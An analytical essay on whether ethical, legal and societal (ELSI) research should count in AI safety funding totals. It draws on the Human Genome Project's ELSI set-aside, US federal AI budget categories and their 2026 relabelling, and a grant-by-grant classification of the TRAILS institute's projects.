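# Whether ethical, legal and societal research counts as AI safety funding

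## What ELSI research is and where the category came from

ELSI research covers the ethical, legal and societal (or social) implications of a technology, and governments usually fund it alongside the technology. The term comes from genetics, and funders now use it for artificial intelligence too. Anyone who adds up public spending on AI safety has to decide whether to include this research.

A foundation with an AI safety programme may classify a study of how local governments should regulate AI as safety, while a government agency may classify the same study under societal implications. Two real grants come close to this example. In 2026 TRAILS, a university institute that two US agencies support with $20 million, gave seed money to a study of how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., turn broad AI principles into everyday practice. Open Philanthropy, the large US funder since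 renamed Coefficient Giving, listed its $423,500 *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant*, for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety", under potential risks from advanced AI.

The local-government study is ELSI research, but it also fits three other labels. Trustworthy AI is a government label for AI that is reliable, safe, secure, explainable, privacy-protecting and fair. Programmes under this label mix technical and social research. For example, the seed round that paid for the local-government study also paid for work on safer autonomous drones. Governance research studies the laws, standards, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

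A safety total is a figure for how much a funder, a country or the world spent on AI safety in a given period. Two totals for the same year can differ enormously because they are calculated using different rules about what to count.

### Three counting rules and two ways of splitting a grant

The technical-only rule counts only research that changes, tests or explains AI systems themselves. The purpose rule counts technical or social research if its stated aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The inclusive rule counts all research on AI's risks and social effects, including ELSI research on systems already in use.

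The technical-only rule and the purpose rule each include projects that the other excludes, so these rules can't be ordered from narrowest to broadest. For example, a project that tests hiring software for bias counts under the technical-only rule but not the purpose rule, while a legal study of who should pay after an AI catastrophe counts only under the purpose rule.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, applied something very like the purpose rule. Lawyers could apply for money to study liability or antitrust, but governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI was ineligible, however good it might be. The rule leaves unclear whose purpose counts. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that Open Philanthropy looked for work likely to reduce catastrophic risk, whether or not the people doing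 the work had that motive. Someone who reads the researchers' abstract and someone who reads the funder's reasons could therefore classify the same grant in opposite ways.

Anyone counting funding must also choose how to classify grants that contain several kinds of work. Whole-grant counting assigns a grant's full value to the category that matches its main aim. Fractional counting splits the value among the categories that the grant's parts fall under.

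Suppose, to invent a small case, that a university team wins $100,000 to study how a county should regulate AI. The team spends $50,000 on interviews with residents and officials about software that the county already uses to screen applications for housing aid. It spends $30,000 on testing that software for errors, and $20,000 on a legal study of the emergency powers the county would need if an advanced AI system caused a disaster. The application gives the residents' and officials' experience of the software as its main aim. The grant then adds these amounts to a safety total:

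| Counting rule | Whole-grant counting | Fractional counting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical-only rule | $0 | $30,000 |
| Purpose rule | $0 | $20,000 |
| Inclusive rule | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The zeros depend on how the team words its summary. If the summary put disaster planning first, whole-grant counting under the purpose rule would give $100,000 instead of $0, even with the same work and budget. Fractional counting would still give $20,000.

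Fractional counting is steadier, but it requires knowing how the money divides inside each grant, and often nobody does. Open Philanthropy tried a rough version, sorting 37 grants by how much of each supported AI governance work. It put 22 grants above 90 percent, four between 35 and 90 percent, and 11 below 35 percent. It described the fractions as guesses with no official role in its budgeting. By these estimates, 15 of the 37 grants mixed governance with enough other work that a single label would misdescribe a good part of the money.

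### The genome project's set-aside

The ELSI category began with a promise to spend part of the Human Genome Project's budget on studying the project's effects on society. The project was an international effort to map and sequence human DNA, and it ran from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran it. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the NIH genome office, made the promise at a press conference in October 1988. According to UNC Bioethics, he did this unilaterally, in answer to a reporter's question, and set the share at 3 to 5 percent.

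The promise responded to fears that insurers and employers might turn away people with a known genetic risk, and to wider unease about the history of eugenics. *From reading to writing genomes* (Mikami, 2025) recounts that Watson nevertheless started the programme without a clear idea of what it should study, and relied partly on two earlier policy reports on genome sequencing for direction.

The share of funding set aside for ELSI research began at 3 percent. It rose to 5 percent at NIH in 1991 but stayed at 3 percent at the Department of Energy, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The department had not planned a set-aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore argued that its decision on whether to set money aside would signal how seriously to take the department.

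Congress wrote the share into law in June 1993. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the director of the genome institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for the institute's general purpose. This money funds proposals on the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project, including patents. The requirement does not apply for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the requirements for funding.

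The institute, called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) since 1997, applies the 5 percent to its extramural budget, the money it grants to outside researchers. The set-aside came to $1.57 million in fiscal year 1990 and $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*. About 71 percent of the 2023 money went to research and training that investigators proposed themselves, and another 22 percent went to centres and other activities that the institute initiated. Only $0.7 million, or 3 percent, paid for ELSI studies embedded in other genomics projects, where the splitting problem from the invented grant would arise.

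ELSI money was part of the genome budget, so any total for genome research included it, but it formed a separate category with its own calls for proposals. According to figures from Dolan and colleagues, between 2018 and 2021 the extramural budget rose from $391 million to $437 million and the ELSI budget from $21 million to $23 million, with ELSI's share staying between 5.12 and 5.37 percent. In practice, the legal minimum had become the approximate amount spent. ELSI spending followed genomics spending, and the formula does not take into account how large the social hazards of genetics are or how far research might reduce them.

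Subject and discipline determined what counted as ELSI research. In 1990 NIH invited applications on nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, and philosophical questions about determinism. The current description, in NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), lists four areas: the design of genomic research, its integration into healthcare, norms and beliefs about genomics, and interactions among organisations in the field. It covers legal, economic and normative analysis as well as data collection. Neither description requires research to reduce some harm, so a historian of eugenics and a lawyer drafting protections for patients could both qualify.

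The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee already oversaw safety in the narrower, laboratory sense. Hanna (1995), in a paper for the Institute of Medicine, traced the committee to the debate that followed a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, about experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources). The committee oversaw the safety of those experiments, but not what employers, insurers or doctors might later do with genetic information, which the ELSI programme took up. Genetics therefore had separate bodies for laboratory safety and social consequences long before anyone needed to classify AI grants.

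ELSI research was never fully separate from safety research. The ELSI working group, which advised both agencies, put the safety and efficacy of new genetic tests among its first three concerns, beside privacy and fairness. In 1991 it also got money for pilot studies of a test that shows whether a healthy person carries a gene for cystic fibrosis. Eight clinical institutions shared $1 million to find ways of offering the test that would protect people from psychological harm, stigma and discrimination. By most definitions, this was research to reduce a hazard, and it was classed as ELSI. Hanna credited the pilot studies with bringing psychological and social effects into clinical studies that had usually dealt with medical safety, reliability and efficacy.

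Someone applying a purpose rule to genetics would therefore count only part of the ELSI budget, and the set-aside figure would not show how large that part is. NHGRI staff have since reviewed more than 600 projects from 35 years by topic, population and research approach, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). Those categories are useful for finding gaps in a field, but anyone applying the rule would still have to read the projects and judge which ones aimed to prevent harm.

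### What the evaluations found

Evaluators spent much of their effort examining whether ELSI research changed anything outside universities. This matters a good deal for classification, because the case that research made anyone safer is weak if it never influenced a decision.

Hanna found that the programme supported academic work well but had no clear route for getting its results to policymakers. In 1991, for example, the working group sent the federal equal employment agency a statement asking for three changes to disability rules to protect workers from genetic discrimination. The agency responded, but its final rules included none of them. The programme's studies of cystic fibrosis testing began in 1992, but Congress's research office published its policy report on the test that August, and much of the debate had subsided by early 1993. Hanna also reported a harsher view from inside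 the programme, that Watson had been willing to fund ELSI as an "unavoidable political tax" on the science. But she was writing only about five years into the programme, before most of the legal results its defenders now cite.

A dispute over the working group's independence led the two agencies to appoint the Joint NIH/DOE Committee in April 1996 to review the group. The committee concluded that the group's responsibilities were much too broad for any single body and recommended splitting its research and policy work. Research grants would stay with the genome project, and a new committee would evaluate them. Policy work would move to an advisory committee in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes NIH.

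The committee accepted that ELSI questions reached across all of genetics and into clinical and social life, while most of the genome project had the narrow task of producing a sequence on a tight schedule. It still called it essential to keep ELSI research inside the project, because being there kept the research connected to the issues the science was raising. ELSI was therefore funded from a budget much narrower than its subject. Counting only that budget would have missed much of the public spending on the social effects of genetics, and a total for sequencing would have had to exclude ELSI.

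The split also changed what the label covered. The working group's policy role had ended by 1997, and other federal committees took over much of that work. The ELSI budget paid for research, along with some training and public resources. Open Philanthropy defined its AI governance grantmaking to include both research and "practice and influence", meaning efforts to get governments and companies to adopt good ideas. A foundation's figure for governance spending can therefore include advocacy that a government's ELSI figure would not.

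In 2022, Dolan and colleagues asked whether the set-aside could produce science policy in the public interest. They largely concluded that policy should come from agencies outside NIH. They also suspected that the source of the money might bias the research. NHGRI aims to bring genomics into the clinic, so studies that have no clinical use or that criticize genome science might be less likely to get funded. They had not shown that this happens, but suggested that a future portfolio review check for it.

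*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises a related complaint by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He held that ELSI research dwelt on second-order social implications, did too little to steer the science itself, and could not be truly independent inside the project. If he was right about steering, that is a reason not to count the whole set-aside as safety funding, though individual projects that changed how scientists or doctors worked could still qualify.

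Watson's motives have attracted more attention than they probably deserve here, since a funder can pay for a study to deflect criticism and still get a useful one. Lori Andrews, a law professor who resigned as chair of the working group in 1996, reported him as saying that he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", though she was a party to the quarrel. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes Watson on the programme's usefulness: "It kept us from being attacked". Hanna, however, heard from people who had worked closely with him that he sincerely believed in the research.

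Defenders of the programme point mainly to its results. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, reported that the programme's director, Jean McEwen, saw its greatest effect in how scientists conduct genomics research. ELSI work helped produce new approaches to informed consent and national guidelines for sharing data from human subjects, and it helped lead to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. Dolan and colleagues also credit it with the evidence behind the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. They argue that before the programme there was almost no literature to draw on when thinking about the social impact of a new technology, and that it would be a mistake to demand direct policy impact from this kind of research.

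These accounts come from people close to the programme. Benowitz worked in the institute's communications staff, and Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI funds. Their accounts can't show how much ELSI research contributed to the 2008 act, as opposed to patient groups or members of Congress. Still, a law against genetic discrimination protects people from a harm, and it seems fair to give the research some credit for it. The delay makes the funding hard to classify, because the act came 18 years after the first grants. An official classifying an ELSI project in 1990 could not have known whether it would contribute to a law or produce only a journal article that nobody used.

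Other funders copied the arrangement with these arguments unresolved. Europe's version, ELSA (the A stands for aspects), dates from 1994 and partly followed the American model (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014, *Adapt or perish?*). In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of €189 million in genomics funding for social and ethical study. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology allocate between 2 and 5 percent. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes 5 percent of geoengineering research funds and adds a requirement that the ELSI research be independent.

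Greenbaum (2026), in *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, sees a "governance turn" in ELSI research, in which researchers who once studied the consequences of genomics increasingly help design the institutions that will control it. His examples include rules for who must recontact patients when the interpretation of a genetic variant changes, and trusts to hold biomedical data. If similar work were about AI, a foundation would probably call it governance research.

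## How US federal accounts separate ELSI from safety

The genome institute's 5 percent set-aside made its ELSI budget easy to find. US federal AI research also has an ELSI category and a separate one for safety and security, but the government's budget tables give no dollar figure for either.

The two categories come from the national AI research plans that the White House issued in 2016, 2019 and 2023 to coordinate research across agencies. Each plan has the same Strategy 3, "Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI", and the same Strategy 4, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) has nine strategies, and the other seven cover topics such as fundamental research, datasets, standards and the workforce.

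The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, drew the line between Strategy 3 and Strategy 4 in a place that fits none of the three counting rules. A US safety total that counts Strategy 4 and leaves out Strategy 3 would therefore not follow any of those rules, although the strategies' titles seem to support that split.

### What each strategy covers

Under Strategy 4, the council defined safety as keeping a system from producing new harm, and security as monitoring the system's integrity. It asked for better ways to test AI systems before release, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as specified. It also asked for defences against attacks such as data poisoning, where someone tampers with the data a system learns from.

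The safety part of the strategy ends with a short paragraph on long-term risks. The council named the existential risk associated with artificial general intelligence, and specification gaming, in which a system learns to hit its numerical target without doing the task its designers wanted. It called these risks difficult to quantify and said they needed more research. An analyst using the purpose rule would count the work described in that paragraph but little else from Strategy 4. Checking that an aircraft's vision system works in fog, for example, is useful but isn't explicitly aimed at reducing severe risks from advanced AI.

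Strategy 3, which covers ethical, legal and societal implications, includes more computer science than its title suggests. The National Science and Technology Council included explainability (methods for showing how a system reached its output), privacy-preserving design, and metrics for accountability, fairness, privacy and bias. Most of this work would count under the technical-only rule.

The rest of Strategy 3 looks more like the genome programme. It covers how AI affects workplaces, how it will change medical care and schooling, and how to counter malicious uses such as deepfakes. One part is about using AI to solve social problems, and the council gave the example of only wealthy hospitals being able to benefit from AI. Research on spreading the benefits of AI is hard to describe as safety research, and only the inclusive rule would clearly count it.

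The council's two strategies partly overlap. Bias is a Strategy 3 subject, but Strategy 4 includes it in a list of concerns about large models. Strategy 4 also includes interpretability, which is closely related to explainability, among the open questions in AI security.

### How agencies report AI spending

The budget tables use a different set of categories. A 2019 executive order required a standard way of accounting for AI research across the government. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing and networking research, responded by creating a budget category for AI and has published consolidated figures since the fiscal 2020 budget request.

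Agencies report their computing research under 12 subject categories called program component areas, which include AI, robotics, cyber security and privacy, and large-scale data. If a piece of work is mainly about AI, the agency reports the money under the AI area, where it counts as core AI. If the work is mainly about something else, the agency reports all of the money under that other area and then estimates how much of it supports AI. Those estimates make up the AI crosscut. The government's AI total is core AI plus the crosscut.

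Suppose an agency spends $9 million on a hospital database and estimates that a third of the work develops machine learning. It reports $9 million under large-scale data and $3 million under the AI crosscut. If another third of the budget paid ethicists to study patient consent, no column would show that spending separately.

Core AI is therefore close to whole-grant counting, and the crosscut is fractional counting. Officials already split budgets by subject to estimate how much of a robotics or data programme is AI. If asked, they could presumably make the same sort of estimate for ELSI or for safety, with the same sort of error.

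The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists agency requests of $3,316.1 million for AI research in fiscal 2025, of which $1,954.5 million was core AI and about $1,361.6 million was crosscut. The council's definition of the AI area mentions both "addressing ethical, legal, and societal implications" and "ensuring safety and security", so the request includes money for both. But the table breaks the request down by agency and component area, not by strategy, so it doesn't show how much was for ELSI and how much for safety.

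NITRD describes this accounting as aligning AI investments with the strategies in the 2019 plan. Officials may think about their programmes that way, but readers can't tell from the tables which spending falls under which strategy. ELSI research would come to $33 million at 1 percent of the request, or $166 million at the genome institute's 5 percent. The tables don't rule out either figure, or one well outside that range.

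The same problem appears on a smaller scale at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST requested $94.8 million for AI in fiscal 2025. Of that, $84.8 million was for core AI, roughly double the $41.3 million Congress had provided for core AI in 2024. The council explains the extra $43.5 million with a single phrase about an AI initiative in the President's budget. NIST works on explainability, bias, secure software and safety testing, so the new money could have gone mostly to Strategy 3 or mostly to Strategy 4.

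The notes are sometimes more helpful, because the council had to explain any change of more than $10 million in an agency's budget. For the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, it attributed $30 million to computing infrastructure for red-teaming AI systems, which means deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses. Most people would call that safety spending. None of the explanations mentions ethical, legal or societal research, but this isn't evidence that agencies spent little on it, because a programme with a small or steady budget would not have needed an explanation.

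One table in the supplement gives figures below the level of whole agencies. The National AI Research Institutes, a group of university-based centres led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), received $118.5 million in fiscal 2023, just under 4 percent of the year's $3,121.9 million for AI before supplemental funds. NSF supplied $64.4 million and the Department of Agriculture $40 million, with smaller amounts from three other agencies. The centres include TRAILS, which funded the local-government study, and an institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography. The table shows what each agency contributed but not what each institute received, so an analyst can't use it to separate funding for legal and societal research from funding for weather research.

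### Programmes by strategy, without the money

The government has published lists of programmes sorted by strategy. An analyst could in principle look up what each programme cost and add up the costs for Strategy 3 and Strategy 4 by hand.

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (July 2024) charts 21 agencies against the nine strategies, using an X to mark "some level of effort". Thirteen agencies have an X for ELSI and 11 have one for safety and security. An X could stand for a workshop or a multi-year research programme, so the chart doesn't show which strategy got more money.

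The report, subtitled *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, covers all nine strategies. Its examples include a Census Bureau pilot that compares satellite images to spot new housing. If everything labeled "trustworthy AI" counted as safety, nearly all federal AI research would count.

The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) followed in November as an appendix to the fiscal 2025 supplement. It has 24 entries under ELSI and 17 under safety and security. The ELSI entries include research on public trust in medical AI, a study of predictive policing, and a review of a tool that New Jersey courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. Three ELSI entries come from the patent office, including guidance on who counts as the inventor when an AI system helps with an invention. The safety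 entries include an assurance framework for an autonomous version of the Army's Apache helicopter, protection of aviation systems against fake GPS signals, and a cybersecurity programme that is one of the NSF's largest.

Listing 24 entries under ELSI and 17 under safety doesn't show that the government spent more on ELSI, because the entries differ in cost. Patent guidance, for example, is probably cheap compared with a project that uses a helicopter. Adding up the cost of every entry would also count some money twice, because some programmes are listed more than once. TRAILS appears twice under ELSI, once as a joint programme of NIST and NSF and once as something NIST supports. A programme on privacy-preserving data sharing appears under both safety and datasets.

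A more awkward problem is that the same work changed category between July and November. Three items that the council had reported under safety and security turned up four months later under ELSI:

| Work | July 2024 progress report | November 2024 appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical foundations for verifying and validating AI (National Nuclear Security Administration) | Safety and security | ELSI |
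| Privacy-enhancing methods for AI that learns from shared datasets (Energy Department's Office of Science) | Safety and security | ELSI |
| The US AI Safety Institute and its consortium (NIST) | Safety and security | ELSI |

The descriptions are short, so some details of the matches are uncertain. In the November appendix, for example, the AI Safety Institute and TRAILS share an entry about NIST's support for their research. But an account that can list the AI Safety Institute under ELSI is a poor basis for excluding ELSI from a safety total. Whoever sorted the programmes probably had reasons each time, since verification helps make a system both trustworthy and safe. The council acknowledged in the progress report that some activities contribute to more than one strategy.

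The progress report lists deepfake research under both ELSI (Strategy 3) and safety (Strategy 4). Strategy 4 includes a detector built by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which finds manipulated video through signs such as lips out of step with the voice. Strategy 3 includes the Department of Homeland Security's survey of digital forgery methods and countermeasures. This division roughly follows the principle behind the technical-only rule, since building the detector is technical research on AI and surveying the field is research on harms. The council departed from that principle when it listed the New Jersey project as ELSI, because the researchers there apply machine learning to refine the courts' tool and reduce racial disparities.

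Some safety work is listed under neither strategy. In the November appendix, the National Science and Technology Council listed NIST's guidelines for red-teaming powerful generative models under Strategy 5, which covers datasets and testing environments. A total based on Strategy 4 alone would miss them, even though they are closer to what safety funders mean by safety than most of the 17 entries.

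Adding up spending across funders can also count the same money twice. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme in the progress report's safety chapter, is a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. NSF and Open Philanthropy could each reasonably include the programme in their own safety spending, and if both did, a world total would have to subtract the overlap.

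### The category disappears in 2026

In May 2026, the National Science and Technology Council published the next budget supplement, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a year after the budget request it accompanies. The supplement's new description of the AI area does not include ELSI.

The description has six focus areas, while the 2023 plan had nine strategies. Only Strategy 3 has no clear counterpart in the description. Human-AI collaboration, datasets and standards remain. Public-private partnerships and international collaboration now share one focus area, and workforce needs appear under the separate component area for education.

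The new text keeps Strategy 4 but renames it from "safety and security" to "security and resilience", and the word "safety" does not appear in the description of the AI area. The content changed less than the name. Under security and resilience, agencies are to strengthen the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, alongside work on cyber threats and adversarial attacks. Interpretability concerns how a system works inside, while controllability and steerability concern whether people can direct or stop it. These topics are central for people who worry about severe risks from advanced AI, and the new text gives them more prominence than the 2023 plan did.

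Officials filed explainability under ELSI in 2024, but its nearest equivalent in 2026 is under security. A NIST scientist could have done the same experiments throughout. In that case, an analyst who excluded ELSI and compared the two years would record an increase in safety spending that came entirely from relabelling.

The council tied the 2026 request to *America's AI Action Plan*, the policy document the White House released in July 2025, and cited none of the three national research plans. The Action Plan's research priorities include interpretability, control and robustness, which helps explain why those terms appear in the supplement. Traces of older ELSI subjects remain. The focus area on human-AI collaboration covers research that protects free speech and "American values", reduces AI's risks and empowers workers, and privacy appears under cyber security. The new wording may suit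 research on AI and free expression better than the old wording did, but probably not research on racial bias in bail decisions.

The money is harder to follow than the wording. These are the AI totals in the two supplements, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year and type of figure | Published | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, enacted, with supplemental funds | November 2024 | 1,805.5 | 1,207.7 | 3,013.2 |
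| 2024, actual, with supplemental funds | May 2026 | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025, requested | November 2024 | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |
| 2025, estimated, with supplemental funds | May 2026 | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | May 2026 | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The 2026 request is about 33 percent below the 2025 estimate and 15 percent below the 2025 request. The second comparison is fairer because, as the National Science and Technology Council noted, agencies tend to spend more than they requested in high-priority areas. Between the two requests, core AI fell by only 6 percent and the crosscut fell by 27 percent.

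Neither comparison shows what happened to ELSI work. After the category was removed, agencies may have cancelled the projects, kept them under another heading, or done a mix of the two that varied by agency. NIST was involved in six of the 24 ELSI entries in 2024, more than any other agency. Its proposed core AI budget for 2026 was $47.8 million, against an estimated $47.1 million for 2025. Those figures are consistent with NIST having continued the work, but equally consistent with it having dropped all six entries and spent the money on something else.

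The reported total for 2024 rose by almost $900 million from one supplement to the next, although both figures include supplemental funds. The Energy Department's share, excluding the nuclear security agency, more than doubled, from $183 million to $408 million. At the genome institute's rate of 5 percent, ELSI funding would have been less than $200 million of the larger total. The revision alone is several times larger than that, which is another reason to be cautious about the precision of ELSI estimates based on these totals.

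In the 2026 supplement, the council also left out the list of programmes by strategy and the table for the AI institutes, and directed readers to an NSF web page for information on the institutes. An analyst could name the federal ELSI programmes in 2024, though not their cost, but can't name them from the 2026 supplement.

The proposed cuts at NSF are the best reason to suspect that ELSI research lost money as well as its label. NSF sponsored four of the 24 entries, including a programme that pairs computer scientists with legal and social researchers to study accountable software. The administration proposed cutting NSF's overall computing research by 57 percent, from an estimated $1,961.9 million in 2025 to $836.4 million in 2026. Core AI would fall by only 25 percent, but NSF's AI crosscut would fall by 69 percent. Work on how people and institutions deal with AI could easily belong to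 the crosscut, because agencies report broad research on human-machine interaction outside the AI area. These cuts were only requests, however, and the council cautioned that they might not match actual spending once Congress had passed full-year appropriations.

There is also a proposal to close NSF's social science directorate, where some researchers studying AI's social effects would naturally apply for money. The closure would appear in the federal AI accounts as, at most, a smaller figure for NSF, which readers couldn't distinguish from a cut to robotics.

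## One institute taken apart: TRAILS

The federal budget tables don't show how any AI institute spent its money, but TRAILS has published enough about its projects for an outsider to classify some of them one by one.

TRAILS is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society. The University of Maryland announced on May 4, 2023, in *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI*, that it would lead the institute, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University taking part. The $20 million comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST. The award was one of seven, worth $140 million in total, and the only one listed under "Trustworthy AI" in NSF's *NSF announces 7 new National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*.

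The agencies required TRAILS to combine technical and social research to get funding. TRAILS applied under the National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), a call for proposals that required every applicant on trustworthy AI to cover what makes a system deserve trust, how to build such a system, and its ethical and societal aspects, all within one integrated programme. NSF also warned that an institute without a clear plan for ambitious advances in foundational AI research was unlikely to qualify.

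Separating the social research from the technical research therefore divides work that the funder paid to have combined. The government also classifies TRAILS inconsistently. The White House science council listed it as ELSI, while NSF runs the award through its computer science directorate.

### Strands, partners and the missing budget

NSF describes four strands of research in the award abstract, which appears in HigherGov's database of government awards under the title *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*. TRAILS's *Research* names a leader for each strand.

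Katie Shilton, who specialises in ethics and sociotechnical systems at Maryland, leads the strand on participatory design, which means involving the people an AI system affects in designing it. For one study, her team searched academic papers and YouTube videos from around the world for examples. They looked at who took part and what resulted, according to the University of Maryland's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026).

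Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at Maryland, leads the technical strand. It develops algorithms and metrics, and tools that make AI systems more robust and help users and developers understand how those systems work. Most of this work would count under the technical-only rule.

The strand on how people form trust is harder to classify. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington who studies decisions under risk, leads it. His researchers use psychological measurement and experiments to find out whether an AI system's explanations make sense to people. These experiments test both the explanation and the person, so they could count as technical or social research.

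Susan Ariel Aaronson, who works on international data governance at George Washington University, leads the governance strand. It documents and analyses the rules for data and technology, and examines how policymakers can involve more people in overseeing AI. Under the plan, ethnographers also study the institute itself to record how technical choices affect governance.

Morgan State works across all four strands, mainly on education and with local communities. At Cornell, the psychologist Valerie Reyna studies how people interpret their use of AI. NIST officials help develop benchmarks, test beds and certification methods, so the standards agency is a research partner as well as a funder.

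None of these descriptions includes a dollar amount. TRAILS describes the division of the money only by institution, saying that no single one receives a majority. The award record doesn't split the budget by strand either. Exact figures for each university would be of limited help, because the universities don't correspond one-to-one with the strands. Maryland has the leaders of the participatory design and technical strands, and George Washington has the governance leader and the engineers who work on drones.

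TRAILS probably has some of the detail needed for fractional counting. Its *Call for Research Funding Proposals*, issued in 2023 for its first round of small grants, asked each applicant for a budget spreadsheet and the percentage of time each person would spend on the project. With those documents, an analyst could split at least the small grants with some confidence.

### Education and outreach

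Part of the $20 million pays for education and outreach rather than research. NSF expected every AI institute to train students and widen participation in the field, and its abstract for TRAILS describes plans for courses for groups ranging from secondary school pupils to executives, as well as work with congressional staff.

In March 2026 TRAILS made 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each, or at most $275,000 in total. Most of the projects are classes, camps or workshops, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. Teachers will write lessons on judging AI-generated text, high school students in Baltimore will attend a summer camp on AI and business analytics, and librarians will learn to use AI search tools. Another project is a game show in which teams of people compare their strengths with a machine's.

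A few of the 11 come closer to research. Brandeis Marshall, who runs the company DataedX Group, will develop a tool to help small and midsize businesses evaluate the risks of their AI systems. Shilton and a colleague will devise measures of success for participatory AI projects and publish case studies.

TRAILS also offered undergraduates ten-week summer research fellowships at Maryland, open to any major, with a stipend of $8,000 (TRAILS, 2026). A student interested in law and a programmer would get the same stipend from the same budget line, so an analyst would have to find out what each worked on before classifying the money.

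The inclusive rule, applied strictly, would not count all of TRAILS's money, because a summer camp about trustworthy AI isn't research.

### Classifying the five grants of August 2026

TRAILS also gives seed grants, small awards meant to get a project far enough along to win money elsewhere. In August 2026, it awarded just over $515,000 to five teams. The grants range from $40,000 to $160,000, but the announcement does not list each team's amount.

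Here are the five projects, classified by their announced aims and methods:

| Project | Method | Technical-only rule | Purpose rule | Inclusive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilding trust after AI failures | Use reports of real AI incidents to study how people's values shape their reactions; compare tailored explanations with technical detail | No | No | Yes |
| Certificate in responsible public health AI | Design four courses with students; study how this affects AI literacy and trust | No | No | Doubtful |
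| How people express trust in AI | Analyse open-ended survey answers with computational linguistics | No | No | Yes |
| Safer autonomous drones | Build small, fast AI models and test them against simulated hazards | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI in local government | Conduct case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C. | No | No | Yes |
| **Sum** | | **$40,000 to $160,000** | **$0** | **About $515,000, or $355,000 to $475,000 without the certificate** |

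Only the drone project qualifies as technical, and its grant could be anywhere from the smallest of the five to the largest, so the technical-only sum is between 8 and 31 percent of the round. If all five grants were equal, each would be about $103,000 and the technical share would be 20 percent.

Sorting the projects by the researchers' departments, which Ventsias (2026) lists, would misclassify some of them, though it would be quicker. Broniatowski is an engineer, but his project on trust after AI failures is mostly psychology. The public health team includes an industrial engineer, but its main product is a set of courses.

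The drone project is the clearest case of safety in the everyday sense. Nan Wu and Peng Wei, both engineers at George Washington, want delivery drones to cope with changing light and unexpected obstacles. Their models interpret images and language together, and a slow or unreliable decision could cause an accident. In TRAILS's *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, Wu contrasts this physical danger with a late answer from a chatbot, which may just be inconvenient.

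The purpose rule still excludes it, because a falling drone is not a severe risk of the kind that rule covers. More reliable vision-language models might eventually help with more dangerous systems, but that isn't the project's stated aim. The whole grant may not count under the technical-only rule, because some of the money pays for making drones work rather than for making them safe. A delivery company that cared only about speed would also want models small and fast enough to run on a drone, and the two kinds of spending are hard to separate when the hazard is a slow decision.

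The local-government project is hard to classify for a different reason. The team plans to produce practical guidance for cities and counties. Joseph Dunne, one of the researchers, said the public sector hasn't kept pace with AI, and he named both efficiency gains and risks to confidential data and cybersecurity. The D.C. government agreed to take part before the proposal had won approval, and Dunne said it was "very interested" in research on using AI to become more efficient.

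Guidance that helps a county adopt AI could make residents safer or expose them to more bad software. The inclusive rule counts the project either way, as research on AI's social effects. The purpose rule excludes it, but would count a very similar set of interviews by the same team about how officials would handle a catastrophic AI failure.

When TRAILS opened, its director, Hal Daumé, gave a reason for studying trust after AI failures that goes beyond public relations. He said that people who trust AI too much may hand over power to systems that don't act in their interest, and that people who trust it too little may miss out on systems that would help them. Many people concerned with severe risks also worry about handing power to AI. But the announced study is about why people react differently to the same success or failure, and which explanations win back their trust. I would need a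 more specific aim to count it under the purpose rule.

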